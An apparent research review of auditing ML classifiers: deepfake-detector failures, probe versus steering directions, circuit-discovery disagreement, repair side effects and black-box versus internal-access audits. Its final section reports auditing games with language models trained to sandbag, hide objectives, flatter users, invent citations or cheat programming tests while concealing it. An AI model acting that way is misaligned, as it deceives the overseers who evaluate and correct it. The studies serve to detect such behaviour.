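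Both models learned from one corpus, ASVspoof2019, and did badly on another, ASVspoof5. AASIST rejected 70% of the genuine speech in the new corpus and SSL-AASIST rejected 58%. There are three possible faults, with very different costs:

- The threshold $\tau$ is in the wrong place for the new data. The repair changes one number.
- The readout weights the embedding badly. The repair changes 161 numbers.
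- The representation $z$ no longer separates genuine from fake speech. The repair means retraining the network.

*Watching the Wrong Thing* uses two tests to choose between possible repairs. The first trains a probe on the embedding to check whether the embedding still separates the classes. The second fits the two repairs that take less work on one part of the new corpus and measures their errors on another part.

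| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe on the embedding, new corpus | 0.859 | 0.996 |
| Error rate as released | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| Error rate with a new threshold | 28.9% | 4.2% |
| Error rate with a new readout | 23.0% | 3.0% |

Moving the threshold removed 85% of SSL-AASIST's errors but only 23% of AASIST's. SSL-AASIST gave most clips in the new corpus a very low probability of being genuine, but it still ranked genuine clips above fake ones, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.0003 separated them well. Even the new readout removed only 39% of AASIST's errors, and AASIST's embedding separated the classes less well than SSL-AASIST's, so a developer would probably have to retrain AASIST.

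Much of this diagnosis didn't require internal access. Adjusting a threshold takes only scores and labelled clips, and the standard equal error rate (EER) shows how well the detector could do with a better one. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fake speech at the same rate as it rejects genuine speech. SSL-AASIST's EER on the new corpus was 4.2%, against an error rate of 28.8% at its own threshold, and that gap alone suggests the threshold is the problem. Access to the embedding is useful for AASIST, where the auditor has to distinguish a poor readout from a poor representation.

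The claim about AASIST's representation is also less secure than the claim about SSL-AASIST's threshold. A linear probe can't rule out information that a non-linear readout might recover, and Gavin_Lee did not test whether retraining removes the remaining errors. The estimate of how many errors a new readout could remove also depends on the layer probed. Probing an earlier part of AASIST gave a higher AUROC, 0.881, and an estimate of 48%. The actual figure was 39%, because the readout receives only the embedding, which has lost some of the information.

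### What the threshold repair costs

The overall error rate does not show how errors divide between false alarms and misses. In the full comparison, AASIST made 702 false alarms and 64 misses, and SSL-AASIST made 576 false alarms and no misses. Together with the published rates, these counts imply that the comparison used 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake clips.

If the new threshold makes the two error rates roughly equal, as the EER threshold does, misses rise from 0 to about 42 for SSL-AASIST and from 64 to almost 300 for AASIST. Gavin_Lee says a real system might choose a different threshold, but the percentages of errors removed don't measure how many fake clips the repair lets through. A bank that uses the detector to stop impersonation might reasonably prefer it as released.

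Gavin_Lee warns that SSL-AASIST's speech model may have seen material related to ASVspoof5 in pretraining, and suggests the In-the-Wild corpus as a cleaner test. Two months before that warning, *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) had reported an independent test of SSL-AASIST on that corpus. With a threshold set on the original data, it rejected 78.7% of genuine speech and missed 0.3% of fake speech, an average error of 39.5%. At the best threshold for the new corpus, both rates were 11.2%. Changing the threshold again removed most of the error, but the remaining 11.2% was much larger than the earlier 4.2%.

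Setting a new threshold also requires labelled examples of the new traffic, which an operator may not have. Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections that need no labels. The most successful reduced the average error on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 24.4%, but on another corpus it made the detector accept every clip. It assumes a fairly even mixture of genuine and fake speech, but 96% of that corpus was fake.

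Sending uncertain clips to a human reviewer wouldn't have helped much either. On familiar data, AASIST's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.659 for the best internal monitor in *Watching the Wrong Thing*. But on the new corpus, it wrongly rejected genuine clips with an average confidence of 0.93. Among genuine clips alone, the AUROC of confidence fell to 0.339, meaning that AASIST tended to be more confident when it was wrong. This reversal isn't visible in the AUROC for all clips together, which was 0.656.

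### A near-perfect probe with no causal effect

The diagnosis above uses probes only to measure the information available, not to explain how the model decides. On familiar data, a probe at one internal site of AASIST reached 98.8% held-out accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9993. *Watching the Wrong Thing* then compared its direction with the class-mean direction, which is the average activation on fake speech minus the average on genuine speech. Both interventions pushed the activations of genuine clips by the same amount:

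| Push applied to genuine clips | Probability of "genuine" afterwards |
|---|---|
| Along the class-mean direction | 0.033 |
| Along the probe's direction | 0.997 |
| Along a random direction | 0.999 |

Intervening along the class-mean direction changed the label, but intervening along the probe's direction had barely more effect than using a random direction. The angle between the two directions would not have revealed this difference, because their cosine was 0.391, well above the average of about 0.09 for random directions.

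In five settings across both detectors, the class-mean direction could change the label and a random direction couldn't, which allowed a fair test of the probe's direction. The probe's direction failed completely in two of these settings. It worked in the other three, but needed a push about 1.8 to 2.5 times as large as the class-mean direction did. (Gavin_Lee counts six valid settings, apparently including one in which neither direction changed the label.) In another setting, a random direction also changed the label, so the apparent success of the probe's direction there meant little.

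The explanation is mathematical. A probe looks for the best way to separate two classes, which depends on how much the activations vary as well as on how far apart the class averages are. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the standard result

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the class-mean direction and $\Sigma$ measures the variation within each class. In an invented example, the classes differ by 2 on one coordinate, with a variance of 4, and by 0.1 on another, with a variance of 0.001. The probe's weights are $2/4 = 0.5$ and $0.1/0.001 = 100$. The second coordinate is a better predictor, so the probe is right to favour it. But if later layers use only the first, pushing along the probe's direction will barely move anything they use.

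Low-variance directions can also mislead a probe by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* shows that a regression probe gives direction $v$ the weight

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance of the direction with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a tiny accidental covariance divided by an even tinier variance becomes a large weight. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe fitted people's birth years most closely, but interventions along its direction worked no better than no intervention at all. A suitable penalty roughly halved the intervention error, although too strong a penalty made it worse again.

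A developer may be able to get a more useful direction without losing much accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. These probes were considerably better than ordinary probes at changing the model's behaviour, and their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

These results bear on the next experiment Zhang and colleagues propose, ablating the direction their probe found to see whether the guard's label changes. If the label changes, and ablating a random direction doesn't change it, the guard probably uses something along the probe's direction. If the label stays the same, the guard may still use the harmful content through a different direction. Ablating the class-mean direction as well would make a negative result more informative.

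### Which findings held on the second detector

Gavin_Lee put the same nine questions to both detectors. Three findings transferred, one held conditionally, three inverted, and two questions lost their meaning on the second model:

| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence predict errors on familiar data? | Yes | Yes | Transferred |
| After an attack changes the label, does evidence of the true class remain inside? | Yes on familiar data, breaks down on new data | Same pattern | Transferred |
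| Does a linear direction affect the label? | Yes | Yes | Transferred |
| Can attacks easily make genuine speech look fake? | Yes | Only on new data | Conditional |
| Which branch of the network carries the evidence? | Neither dominates | The temporal branch | Inverted |
| Which parts of the embedding dominate the readout? | Averages and "master" nodes | Maxima | Inverted |
| Why does the detector fail on new data? | Degraded representation | Misplaced threshold | Inverted |
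| Can an attacker avoid the monitored site and still change the label? | The question applies | Monitor and causal site coincide | Lost meaning |
| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | No single band carries much | No frequency axis to examine | Lost meaning |

"Inverted" is too strong for some of these findings. SSL-AASIST favors its temporal branch, while AASIST has no clear preference between its spectral and temporal branches. AASIST also has a misplaced threshold on top of its other problems. The tally depends partly on the choice of questions, and Gavin_Lee presents three out of nine to show that findings can fail to transfer, not to estimate how often they do.

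The finding about the readout is the most secure because the readout is linear, so its score is an exact sum of contributions. The master nodes, which collect information from both branches, supply about 29% of the score difference between genuine and fake speech in AASIST and 6.8% in SSL-AASIST. An analyst who studied only AASIST could have mistaken a property of one trained model for a property of the architecture.

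Patching SSL-AASIST's temporal branch with activations from the other class had an effect of 0.895, but in a control, random values with the same mean and spread had an effect of 0.645. Most of the raw effect therefore came from disturbing the network, and only 0.250 was specific to the class. The class-specific effect for the spectral branch was 0.008, so the temporal branch still had the larger effect, but subtracting the control reduced the ratio between the branches from 128 to 31.

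Which detector's internal monitor was better at identifying attacks depended on the clips used for comparison. AASIST's monitor separated attacked clips from untouched clips with an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.823 for SSL-AASIST's. But a useful monitor also has to ignore harmless changes such as compression and noise. When the comparison clips had undergone such changes, AASIST's monitor scored 0.851 and SSL-AASIST's scored 0.920. At a threshold fitted to untouched audio, AASIST's monitor raised false alarms on 73% of the harmlessly altered clips, and SSL-AASIST's on 2.5%.

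The two detectors also differ in how their developers augmented the training data, so the different front ends may not be the whole explanation. Training a second copy of AASIST from scratch with the same recipe would show how much the answers vary when the design stays the same.

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) compared detectors that had the same type of front end, a pretrained speech model called WavLM, but different later layers. Three detectors with similar performance relied on different cues. The one with an AASIST back end relied mainly on background and non-speech sounds, another on flaws in individual speech sounds, and the third on word boundaries and the integrity of the frequency spectrum. Masking each detector's main cues lowered its performance, which supports the claim that the detectors depended on those cues. An auditor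 would need different tests for each detector despite their similar scores. Background noise would be an obvious first test for the AASIST detector.

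## Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

The two fake-speech detectors gave different answers to the same questions, but they were different models. Circuit findings would be much less useful to an auditor if two competent analysts could study the same model with the same software and report different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this would happen. Across thousands of reasonable ways to analyse one small language model, the resulting statements about how it works differed in 73.2% of pairs.

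### One task and 15,840 analyses

Mahale starts from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document each system's general logic. A circuit is an obvious thing to include, but it is weak evidence of that logic if a second analyst would report an incompatible one.

The model is GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 connections. The task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Ann". IOI is one of the most studied tasks in the field, so circuit findings should be at least as likely to reproduce here as on other tasks.

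An analyst has to make several choices before the software can return a circuit. Mahale took every option from published code:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantity used to score each connection | 7 |
| Method of ablation | 7 |
| Kind of corrupted input | 4 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold the circuit has to meet | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

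Mahale calls each combination a specification. The planned grid had 18,480 of them, because two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted inputs. Mahale recorded the plan and the decision rules before the main run, so the settings can't have been picked afterwards to make the disagreement look large. One of the seven scoring options then crashed every time because of a software library error, leaving 15,840 specifications.

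Only 7,561 specifications (47.7%) led to a claim. In the rest, no circuit met the threshold. The losses varied widely by metric. Of the 3,960 specifications that used comprehensiveness, 3,947 led to a claim, compared with only 877 that used sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%.

### The flip rate and the filability rule

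A short program turns each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. In the main analysis, the statement says whether most of the circuit lies in early, middle or late layers and whether its size is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in the model's output would have been hard to separate from variation in the circuits.

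The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different claims. If $N$ specifications produce claims and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten analyses of a script classifier result in three different claims, with six analyses supporting the first, three the second and one the third. There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs of analyses, and $6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 = 36$ of them agree, so the flip rate is $1 - 36/90 = 0.60$.

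Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of specifications that yield the commonest claim. The evidence is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

In the example, $\pi^*$ is 0.60. At a tolerance of 0.20, the rule requires 0.80, so the claim fails even though most of the analyses support it.

GPT-2 small failed by a much wider margin. The most common claim, that the behaviour sits in early layers and involves many components, accounted for 41.1% of the specifications. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it sits in late layers and involves few components. In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

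A vague enough claim will always pass the filability rule. Every analyst could agree, for example, that a classifier "uses some of its attention heads". Mahale tested coarser statements, and even one with only two possible values flipped in 39.5% of pairs. But a regulator who adopted the rule would also need a minimum standard for how informative a claim must be.

The grid counts every combination equally, but real analysts tend to use the same few defaults, so the 73.2% figure does not predict how often two real auditors would disagree.

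### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

Mahale then held individual choices fixed to see whether standardising them would solve the problem:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size removed from the claim | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the claim, and circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

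No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. Most of the variation in circuit size comes from the combination of ablation method and corrupted input. The metric explains less than 1% of that variation, but it has the largest effect on the claim. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would therefore standardise the ablation method and corrupted input and overlook the metric.

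Circuit size matters a great deal because about 60% of the analyses produced circuits with either 10 connections or 10,000. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. From Mahale's counts, this must be the most common claim, "early layers, many components", and at least 87% of the analyses behind it produced circuits that large. Random selections of 5,000 connections also all lead to a single claim, so the claim is weak evidence of where the behaviour is. Much of what Mahale treats as a contradiction between "early layers" and "late layers" is a difference between tiny circuits and circuits that include a large part of the model.

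This doesn't eliminate the disagreement. The 27.1% flip rate is an average over pairs of equal-sized circuits, and about 40% of those pairs are large circuits that can't disagree. Excluding them raises the rate to about 45%.

The discovered circuits contain information. Among pairs of equal size, the claim flipped in 27.5% of cases for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones when it included the size class. Without the adjustment for size, random circuits appeared more stable, flipping in 67.7% of cases against 73.2% for discovered circuits, because large random circuits always give the same claim. Mahale found this reversed result first and reports both, warning that pooled figures can mislead whenever the analyses select objects of different sizes.

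The evidence is also limited to one author's study of one small model on one task, which was completing a sentence rather than classifying an input. Mahale had planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but hadn't run it when the paper appeared. The result is best taken as a reason to ask for the same test on a security classifier. For Fetterman's PowerShell circuit, an analyst could vary the patching metric, the pairing of scripts and the set of heads, and count how often the conclusion still points to Layer 12.

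### Different circuits that do the same work

Perhaps it doesn't matter that the circuits differ, because a model may contain several routes that carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence for this in a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word.

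Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, with three runs for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But when the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of words, they found no reliable sign of specialisation. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

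To check that their test could detect a difference when one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that used different components. The same procedure detected the difference. They also found that a common shortcut in evaluation can hide the problem. The shortcut restores every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the circuit includes. This can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the score is then for a much larger circuit than the one the analyst reports.

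Mahale anticipated the objection that his circuits, too, might be interchangeable, and tested whether they succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits gave matching verdicts, both right or both wrong, on 60.3% of examples on average. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies. Suppose that two circuits are each right on 80% of examples. If they're unrelated, they'll agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, which gives a kappa of 0. If they agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing where one circuit fails says almost nothing about where another will. Mahale concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

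That conclusion holds for the whole collection, but it is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. At the low end of the size range, accuracy was only about 51%, which is close to chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits at chance will have a kappa near 0 because neither performs the task. At the high end, accuracy reached 95% and raw agreement 92%, so those circuits give the same answer on most examples and the low kappa reflects only their few errors.

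The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles make them seem. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method and metric fixed and worked with circuits that mostly performed the task, while Mahale varied the method and metric and included many circuits that did not perform it. Mahale also varied the sample of prompts, which is the choice closest to the other experiment, and this had almost no effect on the flip rate.

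An auditor of a security classifier should still care about kappa, because two circuits that agree on 92% of ordinary inputs could give quite different predictions for the edge cases attackers look for.

### Several working circuits in one model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. That is only about twice the 46 or so that two random selections of these sizes would share. Each circuit reaches 100% accuracy with all connections outside it set to zero.

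Circuits also varied when the penalty stayed the same. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy averaged 99.95%, but of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. Other discovery methods were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. ACDC's circuit changed with the order in which it examined the heads in a layer, and edge attribution patching gave a different circuit when only the names in the prompts changed.

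Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no component is indispensable, but their evidence is mixed. They found that a route of only three connections, from the input through the first MLP block and head L10H7 to the output, reaches 86.7% accuracy by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy from 100% to about 31%. The model therefore seems to depend on them jointly, much as in the OR gate example.

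The first pair of circuits points the same way. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second one, yet its accuracy was about 46%. The few connections that the circuits share may matter far more than their number suggests. (It is also possible that the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.)

A very flexible search, choosing from tens of thousands of connections, may also assemble a subgraph that performs the task in isolation but isn't what the intact model relies on. Chen and colleagues interpret their circuits as mechanisms active in normal operation, but a circuit's accuracy in isolation can't establish this.

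The result still means that an auditor who finds one circuit behind a classifier's alarms can't follow the common practice of treating it as the only one, or assume that disabling it would stop the alarms. Analysts can make the search more consistent by requiring the circuit to match the model's full output distribution. With another method, Edge Pruning, circuits from different runs overlapped by at least 34% under this requirement, but by as little as 6% when the circuit only had to get the answer right.

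### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

The natural way to choose among several circuits is to take the one with the highest faithfulness score. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that these scores change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation. Much of the later work, including Mahale's, uses their software library. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the scores at least rank circuits correctly.

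They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured a circuit's faithfulness by how close its output distribution was to the full model's on one set of prompts, and mostly judged its quality by how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. A pair is misranked if the more faithful circuit does worse on the new prompts.

On four language-model tasks, including the acronym task of García-Carrasco and colleagues, ranking circuits by faithfulness put 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the discovery method. These figures are for the gentlest test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from another real prompt. The loss from choosing the wrong circuit was usually small, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 points, or about one or two of the 100 prompts, so some of these misrankings could be noise.

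Zero ablation was much less reliable. In a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made controlled changes to a known circuit and scored each variant with everything outside it set to zero. Faithfulness scores misranked 53.4% of the pairs of variants, and the higher-scoring circuit was worse by 25.5 points on average. Using several metrics offers limited protection, since three different ones sometimes all ranked the worse circuit higher.

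Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model. Replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it matches the model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 of them, on new prompts as well as on those used in the search.

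The restorations show that the context can determine which circuit ranks highest. They are weaker evidence of how often it causes ranking errors, because Geng and colleagues chose cases with persistent errors and tried up to 50 restorations for each. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues' standard of quality involves replacing the rest of the model, so it doesn't directly measure the intact model's computation either.

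### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

One reason two analysts can find different circuits is that they use different examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose certified decisions are guaranteed to hold under small changes to the set of examples. The method deletes a random part of the dataset, runs an existing discovery algorithm on the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. If a component appears in nearly all of the runs, the method certifies that it is in the circuit. If it is absent from nearly all of them, the method certifies that it is outside. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

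With high confidence, these decisions then stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

Here, $\tau$ is the required share of runs and $p$ is the probability of deleting each example. With the settings for the main image experiments, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the formula gives $1.17$, which rounds down to one edit. Protecting against five edits at the same $\tau$ would require $p$ of about 0.89, so each run would use about 11% of the examples. This can work with larger datasets, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits.

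The certified circuits are also smaller. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary one needed 30%. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, certified circuits scored 95%, ordinary circuits 83% and the full model 78%. However, each image circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and is scored only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image a crocodile would score 100%. For a malware classifier, the equivalent score would count missed malware but not false alarms.

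The guarantee covers the choice of examples and nothing else. Another analyst with a different discovery algorithm, ablation method or metric could still certify a different circuit. In Mahale's grid, fixing the sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 points, so a certificate would have protected against the least important source of disagreement. It may be more valuable for a classifier whose training data come from many different sources, as in Fomin's study of guards. (Proofs that a circuit matches its model over a range of inputs are a separate line of work.)

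### Comparing discovery methods on equal terms

It's hard to know which discovery method to trust when researchers test each one on a different task and with a different score. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixes the tasks, the models and the alternative inputs used for patching. It also keeps some test data private so that developers can't tune their methods to it.

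The benchmark scores faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a difference of logits, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the ablated model −1, faithfulness is $4/5 = 0.8$. Mueller and colleagues calculate it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combine the results. This prevents the choice of one convenient size from deciding which method wins.

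They also separate two goals that researchers often confuse. CPR is higher when a method finds the components that help the model perform the task. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so it also reflects components that make performance worse. CMD is more relevant to an audit of misses. Fetterman traced several misses to MLP blocks that pushed malicious scripts towards "benign", and a search for helpful components alone could have missed those blocks.

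EAP-IG-inputs, a version of edge attribution patching with more accurate gradients, did best overall in Mueller and colleagues' baseline comparison, which didn't include ACDC. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG on their copying task in models with more than 160 million parameters, it recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC at the same circuit size. A method with a good average benchmark score therefore still needs to be checked on the classifier under audit.

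The benchmark also includes a model that its designers trained to use a known circuit. Patching each connection separately was the best method for IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, where 0 is perfect. On the model with the known circuit, its AUROC for identifying the right connections was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. The two results come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, but the contrast shows why a faithful circuit isn't necessarily the correct one.

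A shared benchmark makes the choice of method less arbitrary and would remove some of the variation in Mahale's grid. It can't make the circuit unique, because both of Chen and colleagues' circuits could score well. It also doesn't correct the misranking that Geng and colleagues found, because it scores the ordinary models by faithfulness.

### Testing the side effects of a repair

Disagreement about circuits matters in practice when a developer uses a circuit to repair a model. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check such repairs. The paper uses "activation patching" for what is usually called steering, a permanent change to a model's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests. This differs from the diagnostic experiment described earlier.

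Canesse and colleagues collected 400 cases in which one of eight open language models had given harmful help. For each case, they generated 19 variants of the prompt with the same harmful purpose and 10 harmless prompts. Half of the harmless prompts had a similar structure to the original, and the other half reused its harmful words. A good repair should make the model refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants but keep answering the harmless prompts.

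They tested four steering methods on four of the models. Two results for a method called CAST show what an ordinary check can overlook. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 68.3 → 68.2 | 31.2 → 81.5 | 97.1 → 70.8 |
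| Gemma 4B | 58.4 → 57.9 | 18.2 → 58.5 | 98.8 → 76.8 |

After the repair, both models began refusing more than a fifth of the harmless prompts closest to the original failure. MMLU scores alone would have led a developer to conclude that the repair did almost no damage. The refusal figures depend on another guard, WildGuard, which was used to classify the responses. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly flagged them, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher.

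The same design would suit a repaired security classifier. For example, Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off the vulnerable heads in a toxicity filter. They could then have tested each comment whose classification this corrected, together with toxic variants and harmless comments that share its wording. This would show whether the repair had corrected the fault or only shifted the threshold for all similar comments, even if analysts never agreed on the circuit.

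## Whether internal access finds faults that testing misses

Analysts may find faults by looking inside a classifier even when they can't agree on a circuit. An auditor needs to know whether this finds more faults than testing would for the same time and money. The comparison matters because outside auditors generally get only black-box access (inputs and outputs, without activations or weights), as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes.

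Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison on security classifiers. Most of the relevant studies use language models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour, and two use medical prediction models with planted errors, so their results apply to security classifiers only by analogy.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team prepares a model with a hidden problem and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a language model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, the team with the least access would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed.

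*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later set the same challenge for an AI agent, which won 42% of the time. The agent could also use chat and data analysis, so the win rate doesn't show what its interpretability tools contributed.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by including harmless models. Two of their five language models sandbagged, meaning that they hid an ability during tests. The other three performed normally, although the opposing team had given two of them odd habits as decoys. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes for deception. They correctly identified one sandbagger, but they wrongly suspected all three harmless models and were willing to release only the other sandbagger.

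The probes did better than the other methods and would have led to somewhat better predictions, but they also reacted to the decoy habits, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the scores of the sandbagger they had missed, which exposed it. The auditors also cleared one harmless model but changed their minds about the sandbagger they had caught, so they finished with two correct out of five. The game shows that weight access can expose a problem that prompting missed, though the extra hours may have helped too. Access can also be useful without any explanation of the model's mechanism, since the auditors only had to train the model and check its score.

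### Equal budgets for an AI auditor

AuditBench is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then submit ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

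| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, sampling the user's next message, or continuing raw text | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forced first words, with a second model writing many prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Sampled user messages, with a second model writing many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Raw-text continuation, with a second model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
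| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

None of the five tools that needed activations matched the best black-box tools. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the other group with the weaker training, and they lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with the stronger training. Over all 56 models, the average change works out to less than half a point. However, honesty steering alone lowered success by 13 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 3 points on average. An auditor who avoided honesty steering would have got a small benefit from internal access.

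The comparison favours testing in one respect. Black-box tools beat ordinary chat only when a second model generated varied prompts, which the agent could direct with a hint, while the sparse-autoencoder tool drew its features from 50 generic prompts. Some of the gap may reflect better automation. The budgets were also matched only on the tokens the agent itself wrote, not on the second model's work.

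The best example in favour of internal access is a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the automated black-box tools reached 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the improvement from 1 to 8 may overstate how much the autoencoder helps.

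The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant property of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included the causal link between them.

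The analogy with security classifiers fails in two ways. All three winning tools make a model write text, which a script classifier that returns only a score can't do. But an auditor of a script classifier has an easier job, because a malicious script labelled benign is obviously a fault, while a hidden preference has to be inferred from many conversations.

### The same auditor with and without weights

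Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, come closest to isolating the effect of access. They trained small networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage, and planted a false relationship in some of the networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the networks using a tool that ran code, which gave access to the weights in one condition and returned only predictions in the other.

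On the two network sizes tested both with and without access to the weights (3,457 and 38,401 weights), Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs under each condition and raised no false alarms on networks without one. In a separate test, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found the affected group in all three runs under each condition, but raised one false alarm on a control network when it had the weights and none when it didn't. An ordinary script that searched combinations of patient characteristics found the group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70, and its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

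Finding these faults didn't require access to the weights. But because both conditions scored 100%, the experiment can't show whether access would help with harder faults. The networks also had at most 20 inputs, so an auditor could vary each input and every pair of inputs in a few thousand queries. Testing a script with hundreds of tokens this way would take far more queries.

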